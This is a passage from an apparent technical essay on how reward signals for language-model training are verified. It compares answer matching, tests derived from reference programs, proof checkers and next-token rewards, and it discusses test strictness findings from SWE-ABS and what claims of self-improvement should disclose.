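| Answer matching | Whoever solved the problem, or a program that computed the result | Its own attempts | Any reasoning that ends in the reference answer, if the matcher recognises the notation |
| Human-written tests | The tests' author, for each tested input | Its own programs | Any program with the tested behaviour, including wrong ones that the tests miss |
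| Tests derived from a reference program | The program's author | Its own programs | Programs that behave like the reference on the tests |
| Proof checker | Nobody, but someone must state the theorem | Its own proofs | Every valid proof of that statement |
| Majority vote | Nobody | Its own attempts | Only the most common answer, right or wrong |
| Judge that reads a reference | The reference's author | Its own attempts | Whatever the judge finds consistent with the reference |
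| Fine-tuning on a solution, for comparison | The solution's author | The solution | Only that solution |

A proof checker can check a proof of a statement that nobody has proved before, so a developer can use it to reward a model for going beyond what people know. Answer matching needs a reference answer, so it can grade only problems that someone or something has already solved. Training on those problems can still teach a model to solve new ones.

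A label can exist even if no person worked out the answer. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) has a model predict what a program will print, and rewards it with +1 if the prediction matches the real output and −1 otherwise. The real output comes from running the program, but the check still compares the prediction with one stored output, as it would if a person had written that output.

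The proof checker is the signal in the table that most deserves to be called "verified" without qualification. Majority voting deserves it least, because it meets the first two conditions without checking correctness.

### Tests made from a reference program

Developers often make tests by running a trusted program on many inputs and recording its outputs. The model's program earns the reward if it produces the same outputs. Nobody compares the two programs' text, so the model can use any algorithm.

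If the task specifies exactly one output for every input, running a program against unit tests is answer matching repeated once per test. The tests use the reference program's outputs but not its method. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) adds that a reward based on such tests is reliable only if the test suite is complete and the expected outputs are trustworthy.

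Tests recorded from a reference program can reject correct programs when the task leaves something open. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting people by age. If the reference program happens to keep people of the same age in their original order, the recorded outputs include that order, so the tests reject a program that lists two thirty-year-olds the other way round, even though the task allows it. If the task also forbids changing the original list and the reference changes it anyway, a test copied from its behaviour can require other programs to change the list too.

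*Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) requires tests to accept the reference solution and reject plausible wrong ones. These conditions are sensible, but tests can meet both and still reject a correct program that differs from the reference, as the tests in the sorting example do.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how often tests are too specific to a reference solution. The researchers gave GPT-5 the developers' accepted patch for each of the 500 bug-fixing tasks in SWE-bench Verified and had it write stronger tests. The model then generalised tests that seemed too specific to that patch. When the researchers inspected every task by hand, they still found 53 whose new tests required behaviour particular to the accepted patch, and they revised or removed those tests.

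Yu and colleagues report this as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the figure measures how many tasks have faulty tests, not what share of valid patches the tests would reject.

The original tests, by contrast, were too lenient. The revised suites rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But the 53 tasks whose tests had needed correction make up about a tenth of the benchmark and account for 501 of the rejections, or 23%. Some of their tests may still depend on the accepted patch, or agents may have made more mistakes on these tasks.

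One of the paper's examples is hard to classify. The task, from a bug report, was to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The accepted patch also converts the password to text. The original tests used only text passwords, and 25 patches without the conversion passed them. A new test rejects all 25 because they fail on a non-text password, but Yu and colleagues' summary of the request doesn't mention such passwords. The test verifies a requirement if the software had to support them, and otherwise it labels one developer's extra precaution as correct.

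These tests only measured finished agents, but Yu and colleagues suggest using them as training signals. That would reward a model for guessing choices that only the reference contains. Tests derived from a reference are still much less restrictive than the textual similarity reward in SWE-RL, which penalises any difference in the code.

### Predicting the next word for a reward

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a language model on ordinary text with a reward they call "verifiable". Language models normally learn to predict the next token directly, but here the model reasons about what comes next before predicting it. The reward is 1 if the prediction exactly matches the beginning of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise. Dong and colleagues say this reward needs no external annotation, whereas ordinary answer-checked training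 requires a labelled dataset.

Others classify the same idea differently. The taxonomy of unsupervised rewards by He et al. includes it because the text provides a hidden ground truth without human labelling. *RLP* (2025) calls the reward in its own, related method "verifier-free". *From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) calls the next-token reward a pseudo-reward, because a passage usually has many valid continuations. It also describes its own method as free of supervised intervention, although that method rewards a model for solving 7,500 MATH problems.

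The objection about continuations is sound. Suppose a solution to the letters problem reads "12 pages a week". A model that predicts "per" after "12 pages" is equally correct but gets no reward. Dong and colleagues trained only on positions where a small model was uncertain about the next token, to focus on difficult predictions. But a model can be uncertain because a calculation is hard or because the choice of words is arbitrary. On the hardest positions, the trained model matched the text only 23.8% of the time.

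The reward also doesn't depend on whether the text is true. If an author wrote that 9 × 5 is 50, the model would be rewarded for predicting 50. The check compares the prediction with what the author wrote, so the gradient identity applies in full. If $J$ is the probability that the model reasons its way to the author's next token, the update follows the likelihood gradient of that token, weighted by $J$. Ordinary pre-training uses the same token as its label. This method adds reasoning that the model writes before making its prediction.

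The text in this experiment was also hardly raw. Dong and colleagues trained on OmniMATH, a set of 4,428 competition problems with solutions that people had already worked out, and the model earned rewards for predicting those solutions piece by piece. By the table's criteria, this is closer to fine-tuning on reference solutions than its name suggests, although most of the text the model trains on is its own reasoning.

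The method improved the model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 71.1% on MMLU-Pro, and from 51.2% to 56.3% on 200 mathematics questions, a gain of about ten questions. Further reinforcement learning on 256 problems with known answers took the improved model to 58.3% and the original to 52.7%.

Dong and colleagues also continued ordinary next-token training on the same text, which cut the score on those 200 questions to 10.7%. This is a weak baseline, since the training evidently damaged the model's ability to reason at length. A run that rewarded correct final answers to the OmniMATH problems would have been more informative, because it would show whether rewarding every uncertain token adds anything beyond rewarding the final answer.

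### What a claim of self-improvement should disclose

A developer who says that a model improved itself should first state who or what solved the problems, wrote the tests or produced the reference answers, and whether that source was a stronger model. The number of labels matters too, because even a small number can have a large effect. *TraPO* reports accuracy close to fully supervised training with only 10% of the labels. The count should include any labels used to choose settings or checkpoints, as in most of Prasad and colleagues' experiments.

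Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately what information a system has during training, in use and in the final evaluation. One system in their survey, PyTester, writes tests from a description alone, but its training rewards come from running a reference program. Another, CURE, trains without reference programs but uses known-correct tests to label the programs it generates. Describing either system as working without reference code would be partly true, but would leave out PyTester's reference program and CURE's known-correct tests.

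References can also affect verification indirectly. If one model writes a description from faulty code and a second model writes tests from that description, the tests may treat the faulty behaviour as correct, even though the second model was never given the code. In ColBench, the reference programs helped determine which tasks the benchmark included.

The developer should also report what the writer's prompt contained, what share of the preferred responses came from a reference, and how often the check rejects correct outputs or accepts wrong ones. A matched control without the reference would show how much the reference contributed.

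These details should be stated for each training run, because they can differ within a single paper. For Pang and colleagues' ARC runs, it would be enough to say that the dataset supplied the correct option for every question, that the model wrote every response without seeing that answer, and that a random guess passes the check about one time in four. The description of their GSM8K runs would also have to mention that some of the preferred responses were human-written solutions.
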